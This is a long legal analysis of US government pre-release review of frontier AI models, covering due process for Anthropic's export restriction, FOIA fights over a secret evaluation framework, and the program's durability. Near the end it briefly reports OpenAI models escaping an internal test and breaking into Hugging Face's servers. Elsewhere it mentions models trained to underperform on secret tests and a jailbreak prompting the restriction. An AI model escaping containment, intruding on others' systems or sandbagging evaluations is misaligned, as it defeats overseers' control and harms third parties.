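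A liberty interest can arise when the government damages a company's reputation and shuts it out of business. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit held that the military should have told a dairy company about its doubts regarding the company's integrity before denying the company contracts because of them. The Pentagon's public designation of Anthropic resembles that case, although the courts have disagreed about whether the designation was constitutional. The June 12 letter is less similar to the dairy case, because Lutnick sent it privately and did not accuse Anthropic of dishonesty.

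### Weighing the June 12 letter

Courts usually follow the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process the government owes. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that he no longer seemed to be disabled. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that the agency already had enough evidence, and the agency ended his benefits. He argued that he should have had a hearing first.

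The Court weighed the importance of the benefits to Eldridge, the risk of a mistake that better procedures could prevent, and the government's interests, including the cost of those procedures. It ruled against him. The decision to end his benefits depended mostly on written medical reports, so a hearing beforehand would have done little to make it more accurate. Eldridge could also have a hearing later and collect back payments if he won.

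Lutnick gave Anthropic far less process than the agency gave Eldridge. The company reportedly had under ninety minutes to comply. The legal ground in Lutnick's letter, as Freifeld of Reuters described it, was the risk that foreign military intelligence users would obtain the models. But Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reported that he did not mention cybersecurity, although officials were worried about a jailbreak. If Anthropic had answered the letter as written, it would not have addressed that concern.

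Anthropic had a lot to lose. Lutnick restricted its two best models "until further notice," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so the company could not know that the restriction would end in eighteen days. It could keep selling its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But unlike Eldridge, it had little prospect of recovering what it lost during the restriction.

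The risk of a mistake was also considerable. Much depended on whether the jailbreak let Fable 5 do anything that other public models could not, and Anthropic's later tests suggested that it did not. Officials could have sent the company the evidence and asked for a written reply. A trial would have added little, for the same reason a hearing would have in Eldridge's case.

The government says Anthropic already knew what the problem was because officials had asked the company to fix it. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's claim that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls. A conversation can be enough to satisfy due process. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that a school may suspend a student for up to ten days after explaining the accusation and the evidence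 and hearing the student's side, which can take a few minutes.

Anthropic agrees that officials described the jailbreak to it but says they gave only verbal evidence. Four members of Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) when officials first raised their concerns, and whether they gave Anthropic the factual basis and a chance to fix the problem. The answers would probably matter more to a judge than the ninety minutes, because a company that has discussed a problem for days needs less time to respond to an order about it.

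The government had a strong interest in preventing cyberattacks, but giving better notice would have taken very little effort. Its main evidence was a report by Amazon's researchers, which it could have summarized in a paragraph. Based on the public record, officials could probably suspend the models without a full hearing, but they had no good reason to leave the jailbreak out of the letter.

A claim of bias would be hard to prove. Courts presume that officials are honest, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that the same body may investigate a case and then decide it. Anthropic was suing the administration at the time, and officials were angry with the company, but neither fact shows that Lutnick had made up his mind before seeing the evidence.

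Anthropic could also have complained that the government restricted its models but not similar ones. Mark and Scher discuss a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before it would connect her to the water supply, but asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue even though she belonged to no group that the law specially protects, but she had to show that the difference in treatment was irrational. The government could answer that a trusted partner had brought it a jailbreak for Fable 5 but not for GPT-5.5. Mark and Scher think such claims by AI developers are very unlikely to succeed.

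### The wind farms in Oregon

Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. One site was inside restricted airspace that the Navy used for training, and the others were within seven miles of it. Ralls notified CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, only in June, after learning that the Defense Department would otherwise start a review. Ralls answered the committee's questions and gave a presentation. The committee ordered the company to stop building, and in September President Barack Obama ordered it to sell the projects within ninety days. Other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace, and nobody told Ralls what the danger was.

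*Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) reports that no federal court had considered how due process applies to the committee before the Ralls case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the 2026 ruling against Anthropic, wrote for a unanimous panel that Obama's order was unconstitutional. Before the president prohibited the purchase, the government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence, and let it respond. The company's meetings with the committee were not enough, because nobody had told Ralls what concerns it needed to address.

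Henderson relied on earlier cases about groups that the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations. In one of them, the D.C. Circuit held that a group with a small American bank account had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence. The group did not have to show that its reply would have changed the outcome. It is hard to see why a developer with billions of dollars in sales would not have the same rights.

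The comparison with June 12 is imperfect because Obama's order was permanent, while Anthropic lost its models for eighteen days. In that respect, Lutnick's letter was more like the committee's temporary orders to stop building, and the D.C. Circuit sent Ralls's objections to those orders back to the trial judge without deciding them. *Ralls* therefore gives developers strong support against a lasting ban but weaker support against a short suspension.

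The ruling did not prove unworkable. The government later produced unclassified documents, as the title of vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* indicates, and the two sides settled in 2015.

### A threshold that developers cannot check

Due process also prevents the government from punishing a company for breaking a rule it could not have known about, a protection lawyers call fair notice. In 1995 the D.C. Circuit canceled a $25,000 fine against General Electric over its handling of a contaminated solvent. The court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own rules, but found that a company reading them in good faith could not have identified that meaning with "ascertainable certainty." In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against Fox and ABC over brief swearing and nudity, because the commission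 had not warned broadcasters that either could count as indecent when so brief.

The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models seems to be an extreme case. General Electric could at least read the rules and argue about them, whereas a developer without access to classified information cannot see the threshold or run the tests, and so cannot design a model to stay below it. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objected to the June 12 letter partly because companies must be able to adjust their conduct to a rule before the government applies it to them.

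But the fair-notice doctrine mainly protects companies from penalties, and there is no penalty for crossing the threshold. Suppose a developer runs public hacking tests on its model, decides the model is unremarkable, and releases it without asking the NSA, which then finds that the model is covered. If nothing else happens, the developer has no claim. If the Commerce Department requires a license for future exports, the developer has lost sales but has not been punished for the release. If the department fined the developer for the release, a court would almost certainly cancel the fine.

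The government can also argue that the developer could have asked. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer request a decision before release, and in a 1982 case about shops selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said it tolerates more uncertainty in a rule if businesses can get the rule clarified. This is a good reply to a developer that never asked, but being able to ask is less useful for planning. The developer gets its answer after paying to train at least an early version of the model, and it can't learn from a simple yes what to change.

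### The government's replies

The NSA has good reasons to hide its tests. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which weaknesses worry the agency. These risks justify withholding the tests but not refusing to give any reasons, because *Ralls* allows the government to withhold only what is classified. The agency can tell a developer the general area in which its model failed without revealing the tests.

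**Urgency** is the best answer to the complaint that Anthropic had no hearing before it lost its models. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry from a cold-storage company without first holding a hearing, since people might otherwise have eaten it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an imminently dangerous model the same way. Lutnick weakened this argument in June by leaving Americans free to use both models, since American criminals could also have exploited the jailbreak. Urgency also does not explain why the government gave no reasons, which would have taken a few minutes to write.

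If the government acts first, it normally has to give the affected party a hearing soon afterward. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which regulators could suspend an indicted bank official and take up to ninety days to decide his challenge. Anthropic had a chance to respond sooner than that. Freifeld reported that its senior technical staff were due at the Commerce Department on the Monday after the letter. On June 26 Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The department lifted the controls four days later, after what Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) described as a review.

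These talks partly answer the complaint that nobody listened to Anthropic, but they differed from a hearing. The banker's case had a deadline for a decision, and a grand jury had already found enough evidence to charge him. The department had no known deadline for deciding Anthropic's case, and the members of Congress were still asking what it would need to see before restoring access. A company wins a hearing by showing that the government is wrong. Anthropic got its models back after improving its filter and making promises to the government, so it is unclear how much its evidence mattered.

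**Consent.** A developer's consent is a good answer to complaints about the voluntary review, because a developer that gives the NSA thirty days with a model cannot complain about losing them. But letting the government test a model does not mean agreeing to a later ban. The trial judge in *Ralls* thought the company gave up its rights by buying the wind farms without asking CFIUS first, knowing the president might step in. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the government cannot escape due process by announcing that it may take property in the future. By the same reasoning, the export-control bureau's warning to developers who bypass the review did not reduce their rights. Consent is therefore a poor answer to complaints about the June 12 letter.

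### The least that would satisfy *Ralls*

Suppose the NSA's classified tests show that a new model can break into the controls of power plants, and an outside researcher has reported a similar problem. The Commerce Department wants to restrict the model indefinitely. To satisfy *Ralls*, officials would have to:

1. Tell the developer which model they plan to restrict, what the restriction would cover, and, as far as they can without revealing secrets, why.
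2. Give it the unclassified evidence, including the researcher's report.
3. Let it reply, and consider the reply before the restriction takes effect.

A letter, an attachment and a few days would be enough. In a real emergency, officials could probably suspend the model first and complete these steps promptly afterward. They would not have to call witnesses or disclose the NSA's test tasks, the model's scores or the threshold.

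The question is harder when all the evidence is classified. The government had relied on both classified and unclassified evidence against Ralls, so the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether a company may lose its property on secret evidence alone. In a 2012 case about an Oregon charity that the Treasury had accused of supporting terrorism, the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. Federal courts in Washington, D.C., do not have to follow that decision, but a summary would work well for AI models. Officials could write, for example, that the model helped attack industrial equipment whenever a user claimed to be an authorized tester. The developer could then check the officials' claim and repair the safeguard without seeing the classified tests.

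## Public accountability when the standards are secret

A developer can at least ask officials what worries them about its model, but its customers, outside researchers and most members of Congress have seen neither the standards nor the procedure that officials follow. The government has a good case for hiding the tests but a weaker one for hiding the procedure, which has been the subject of most of the dispute since August 2026.

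### What is known about the August framework

Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework before the White House announced on August 3 that it was complete. The next day, officials went through it with a larger group of companies at the White House. Forlini (2026) named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document.

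What outsiders know about its contents comes mainly from people who attended these meetings or heard about them. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief by a nonprofit that is suing for the text, collects the press reports:

- A covered model is a closed model with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security. The framework apparently defines neither "closed" nor "advanced" clearly.
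- During the review of up to thirty days, the model stays in a high-security environment. The developer's own employees have restricted access to it, and a log records who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Open-weight models are exempt.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption after the August 4 meeting, but the executive order does not mention it. The exemption is surprising because an open-weight model cannot be recalled after its release. Officials may have had good reasons, such as that reviewing American open models would do nothing about Chinese ones. But they have not explained the exemption publicly, so outsiders can only guess at their reasons.

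The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for a covered model but does not call for classifying the framework. Axios reported that policymakers had expected to see details. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

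### The campaign for its release

Shortly before the August 4 meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's exports. The senators wanted clear rules instead of shifting instructions from the White House, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On August 7 Protect Democracy asked ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the review. ONCD replied that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days, and the group sued all four on September 1.

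A week later, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

In mid-September, OSTP responded to the lawsuit by releasing 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned from them only that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information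 on AI Testing Framework*.

In a letter of October 30, ONCD said the four offices had found 30 relevant records and would release none of them, not even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the letter:

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
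| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Outsiders cannot read the messages, but the government's index describes the partners as cleared for access before release. In July a White House official had said that no permission was required or granted for the release of GPT-5.6. That may be true of general releases, but the index suggests that officials were approving early customers. The first message dates from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, and the last from more than two months after that model's general release, so the practice apparently continued after the June stopgap.

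The draft order is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority. The four offices may therefore have no separate memorandum explaining which statute supports the review. However, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on such questions, is not a defendant and could have one.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on the refusal, and the text had not leaked by early December.

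### The rule against secret law

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the requester sues, a judge reviews the refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and expects the agency to justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case.

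The act also requires agencies to publish some material without waiting for a request, including general policies and legal interpretations they have adopted. This is meant to prevent secret law, the rules an agency applies but keeps from the public. In 1975 the Supreme Court considered memos from the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel, who decides whether to bring workers' and employers' complaints before the board. The retailer Sears had asked for memos on earlier complaints. The Court ordered the release of those that explained why the general counsel had refused to bring a case, because a refusal ended the matter. It let the agency withhold memos about cases that were going ahead, because those cases had not yet been decided.

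The August framework looks more like the first kind of memo. The White House called it complete, and it tells developers how the government intends to deal with them. FOIA's publication duty covers statements of policy as well as binding rules, so it could apply even if officials argue that a voluntary framework is not law. The government's best defense under the APA is that the framework only states a policy and so needed no public comment, but being a statement of policy is also a reason to publish it under FOIA.

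The usual penalty for failing to publish a policy is mild. The agency generally cannot use the policy against someone who had no actual notice of it. Companies that attended the August 4 meeting had notice, so the penalty could help only companies that officials did not invite.

### The exemptions

Exemption 5 protects internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as advice to the president, but it is a weak reason to withhold the framework. In 2013 Judge Ellen Huvelle ordered the Obama administration to release a presidential directive on foreign aid, which was unclassified and had circulated widely within the government. She thought the president should not be able to govern through such directives without public oversight. The August framework went outside the government, to private companies with their own interests in it. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat letters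 from Indian tribes to the Interior Department as internal, because the tribes were seeking water that others also wanted.

The government would have a better argument for withholding the framework if it were still a draft. Forlini reported that the companies had reviewed a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the document was final, but this contradicts the White House's statement. An agency must usually also show that release would foreseeably harm an interest that the exemption protects. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) confirms that the office considers foreseeable harm when it answers requests.

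The exemption fits the draft executive order much better. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold a legal opinion about the FBI's access to telephone records, partly because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as policy. The public may therefore see the framework long before the legal theory behind it.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret. ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyberattack warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A procedure officials wrote for reviewing models is neither, although a passage in it might describe a specific threat.

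To withhold the trusted partners' names, the government also relies on Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information. It says the names come from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence. Those lists would probably qualify, since in 2019 the Supreme Court let the Agriculture Department withhold individual grocery stores' food stamp sales, which the stores kept private. But the exemption is a poor reason to withhold the criteria for choosing among those customers, because the government supplied the criteria or at least applied them.

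The government's strongest claim is under Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. The order does not mention classifying the framework, but authorized officials may still be able to do so under a separate 2009 executive order, which covers many kinds of information whose release could damage national security. ONCD says releasing these records could cause "grave damage."

That is hard to reconcile with how officials treated the framework in August. If it was classified on August 4, the company representatives who read it should have had security clearances. If officials classified it after Protect Democracy's request, the 2009 order required the head of the agency or another designated senior official to take part in or direct that decision. Either could have happened. The framework may also quote the classified threshold, in which case officials could black out those lines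 and release the rest. A judge can check by reading the document in private.

However, judges seldom overrule the executive branch about what is dangerous to release, and the rule against secret law probably does not override Exemption 1. In 2012 a federal judge in New York let the government withhold a classified report on how it interpreted a surveillance provision of the Patriot Act. The following year, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that officials had used the provision to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls.

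Protect Democracy therefore has a good chance of getting at least part of the framework if a judge doubts the classification, and a poor one otherwise. Either way, it will have to wait. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025 and that even simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days.

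### White House offices under the act

Like the APA, FOIA exempts White House offices that only advise the president, and it also exempts the president's immediate staff. OSTP has had FOIA regulations for years. ONCD's status under the APA is unsettled, but it proposed its own FOIA regulations in March 2026, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), and it answered Protect Democracy's request without claiming to be exempt from FOIA.

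This makes it awkward for ONCD to argue later that it is not an agency, but ONCD could still do so. The National Security Council followed FOIA for years before it changed its position, and the D.C. Circuit did not hold that earlier practice against it.

If the president's closest advisers took over the review, the public could lose access to most of the records for years. The advisers' files fall under the Presidential Records Act, and the public normally cannot request them until five years after the president leaves office. Messages they sent to the Commerce Department might still be available from the department.

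### When companies help write the rules

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) applies when the government sets up or uses a group for advice and the group includes outsiders. The group needs a charter and a fair balance of viewpoints. It must announce its meetings and normally hold them in public, though it can close them to discuss classified information or trade secrets. If the act had applied to the August framework, the companies could not have been the only outsiders to comment on it.

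The Federal Advisory Committee Act probably did not apply. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a group of officials who wrote a national energy policy and met with energy executives. Two organizations sued for the group's records, arguing that the executives had in effect been members. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them in 2005, holding that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but there is no public evidence that any of them could block it. Officials can also generally meet companies to exchange information, or to hear each company's own opinion, without creating an advisory committee.

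A December arrangement raises the question more directly. The chairs of the administration's AI task force and leaders of AI companies agreed on December 3 to set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. If company leaders have a formal say in what the task force recommends, the act may cover the arrangement. The administration could reply that each company was negotiating promises about its own conduct, not giving advice. That reply would be reasonable for the commitment to hire auditors, but less so for any standard the group proposed for the rest of the industry.

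### Congress and inspectors general

Congress can examine the review without making anything public. The intelligence committees can ask the NSA for a classified briefing on the threshold, and other committees can question officials or withhold funding. A committee can also subpoena the framework, but usually only with the support of its majority. Republicans have controlled both chambers since January 2025, so the Democratic senators who wrote letters could not compel an answer.

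A 1928 law helps the minority somewhat by letting any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from an executive agency such as the Commerce Department. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that members could sue if an agency refused, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2023 after the members dropped their case. It is therefore uncertain whether courts would enforce a request today.

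It is also hard to know which official to question. 高 reported in August that the White House had put no single department or official in charge of dealing with AI companies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick led the work together, so each could truthfully tell a committee that the others would have to give part of the answer.

Inspectors general audit federal agencies from the inside. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine how officials evaluated the jailbreak before the June 12 letter, and the NSA's could check whether the agency applies its threshold consistently. Both can read classified records and report to Congress. But ONCD and OSTP, which made the request to OpenAI, have no inspector general. Inspectors general also have less job security than they used to. Trump dismissed about seventeen of them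 in January 2025. A judge found the dismissals illegal because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them.

### What officials could publish

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them. Criminals could also use a list of trusted partners to identify which companies have a powerful hacking tool worth stealing, and which banks or hospitals have not yet had a chance to use it to repair their systems. Even the framework may contain details about how officials guard an unreleased model. Developers might share less with the government if they expected the information to become public.

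These are reasons to withhold particular facts, but few apply to a description of who decides, by when and on what grounds. Officials may also find an unpublished procedure convenient because it is harder to challenge in court, but that is not a security reason to keep it secret.

The government has already published a similar procedure. When its agencies discover a flaw in commercial software, they must decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep it secret for spying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the rules in 2014 and obtained a redacted version. In November 2017, during Trump's first term, the White House published a charter that names the participating agencies, the factors they must weigh and how they settle disagreements. The flaws and a classified annex stayed secret.

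Officials could do much the same for frontier models by publishing:

1. The framework, without the threshold or any security arrangements that would help a thief.
2. The statute or other authority they rely on, and how they choose trusted partners.
3. How many models they have reviewed, how long the reviews took, and how often they asked for a delay or a change.
4. A short account of the results for each model after its general release.

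There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company a figure in the third item referred to, so officials might have to publish those figures a few months late. CFIUS already publishes yearly statistics on its reviews while keeping the companies' filings confidential.

The last item would be the most useful to researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August 26 OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that researchers working on this kind of failure cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it. Officials could briefly say whether it does without revealing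 any of the tests.

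## Whether the arrangement can outlast an administration

Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, and no statute requires the next president to continue pre-release review. Its survival depends on the executive order behind it, on CAISI and its testing staff, and on whether developers keep submitting their models out of habit. So far, the testing office and developers' habit of submitting models have lasted longer than the executive orders.

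### The one-line revocation of Biden's order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected a model's weights from theft and to disclose the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023, section 4.2). Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The order did not let officials delay a release.

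Biden's order listed as one danger a model that could automatically find and exploit software flaws. Two and a half years later, Claude Mythos alarmed the Trump administration for the same reason.

The department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but had not finished it by January 20, 2025, when Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. The revocation is one line in a list of 78 executive actions (Federal Register, 2025), and Trump's stated reasons mention diversity programs, the border and climate policy but not AI. Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. If the department had finished its reporting rule, officials would probably have had to take public comments before repealing it.

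A later president could revoke Executive Order 14409 just as easily, or let the work lapse. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds. The Treasury, for example, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order required it to set up.

### The canceled signing of May 21, 2026

Trump almost did not sign Order 14409. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the text, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role in testing, but the intelligence agencies wanted that role too. National Economic Council Director Kevin Hassett suggested a licensing system like the FDA's drug review, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media.

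The draft that emerged was much milder than Hassett's idea. It would have let developers give the government up to 90 days of early access, and it already contained the same disclaimer of mandatory licensing that appears in the signed order. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cites press reports that some technology companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

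On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House AI adviser in March, had phoned Trump that morning without telling the staff. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He now warned that a voluntary review could turn into de facto licensing, slow American companies and help China. He also reportedly feared that a future administration could easily make the review mandatory.

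It is less clear who else influenced Trump. Semafor reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg together persuaded the White House, with help from sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

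Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. One of Axios' sources said the president "just hates regulation."

Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a version with a 30-day window. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. The only other notable change the lobbying firm BGR Group found was that officials would consult NIST through the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won on timing but lost the larger dispute.

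Between the cancellation and the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that until Congress made AI policy more stable, it would depend on whoever had spoken to Trump last. They were right that nothing obliged the president to follow any process. But the policy survived the cancellation. Mythos could still find flaws in the software of banks and hospitals after May 21, so officials had as much reason to want a review as before. A future president who revokes the order may face the same problem.

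### When officials must explain a change of policy

The APA gives some protection against abrupt changes of policy. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox* (2009). The FCC had usually tolerated a single expletive in a broadcast, but it changed its policy in 2004 and then found that two of Fox's live awards shows had been indecent. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the FCC had adequately explained the change. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but it need not prove that the new policy is better. It must explain more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

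In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Court applied this duty to a policy an agency had created informally. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security had issued a memo that let people brought to the country illegally as children apply to stay and work. About 700,000 people were enrolled when the Trump administration moved to end the program in 2017. The Court held, again 5–4, that the department had acted arbitrarily. The department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or how far people had relied on the program when they enrolled in college, started careers and bought homes. The memo said it conferred no substantive rights, but the Court said this did not automatically make their reliance irrelevant.

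*Regents* may not protect the review of frontier models, even though Order 14409 has a similar disclaimer. Suppose a regional bank has planned its security work around receiving covered models early, and a new administration drops the framework without explanation. The bank could say that it relied on the program. But in *Regents* the government itself had granted the work permits, whereas the bank gets the models from a developer, which could keep supplying them. And if the president ends the program by revoking the order, the bank cannot challenge the revocation under the APA, because the president is not an agency.

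CAISI's testing has little more protection. In 1993 the Supreme Court considered the Indian Health Service's decision to close a program that treated disabled children in the Southwest and use the money elsewhere. The Court held unanimously that judges could not review that decision under the APA, because Congress had given the agency a lump sum without requiring it to run the program. Congress's allotment for CAISI likewise sets only a maximum.

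A court reviews a change of policy only if the APA lets it review the agency's action. The informality of the government's model review therefore makes it hard for a developer to challenge and easy for a later administration to end.

### How the testing office survived

The AI Safety Institute looked vulnerable in early 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that the institute had survived the revocation of Biden's order. But two weeks after Kelly left, the magazine called it "effectively done for" because the administration reportedly planned to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

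Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute and renamed it CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security, but he left in place the institute's core work of testing models under voluntary agreements. He also gave CAISI the task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

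Testing probably survived because it also served the new administration's goals. Trump's second order had listed national security among the purposes of AI dominance, and tests for hacking ability fit that purpose. CAISI renegotiated the two testing agreements from 2024 but did not end them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) overlooks those agreements when it reports that the administration spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" Biden had built.

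The office has had more trouble keeping its leaders. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall as director instead. Fall lasted three months, Axios reported.

CAISI has also lost some of its independence. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage it, Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to them. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

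Moving experts to the White House may improve coordination, but White House staff often leave with the president. The next president could then inherit an office with the same name and budget but without the people who knew how to test a frontier model.

### Whether voluntary practice hardens

Voluntary standards, which lawyers call soft law, sometimes outlast the officials who wrote them. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes how this happened to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks:

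- In 2013 President Barack Obama ordered NIST to write the framework, and NIST published it the next year. Congress then wrote NIST's role into law but kept the framework voluntary.
- In 2016 the annual security audits of federal agencies began to follow the framework's categories.
- In 2017, during Trump's first term, the White House made agencies report within 90 days on how they were applying it. Those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets.
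- Government contractors adopted it, and Ohio, Utah and other states gave companies that follow such standards a defense in lawsuits over data breaches.

Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012, had no such success. The administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make the principles enforceable, but industry and privacy groups both attacked it and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's power to make its own agencies and suppliers follow the cybersecurity framework. It had no similar power over how Facebook treated its users. Liu thinks AI is closer to cybersecurity because developers want federal contracts.

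Government purchasing could plausibly make testing routine, since the government could refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not tested. But Anthropic kept releasing leading models after the Pentagon excluded it, so losing government business does not force a developer to cooperate. The cybersecurity framework was also public, so an Ohio legislator could cite it in a bill and a hospital could require its suppliers to follow it. Neither can do that with the August framework or the NSA's threshold because they are secret, which makes it harder for the review to spread outside the government.

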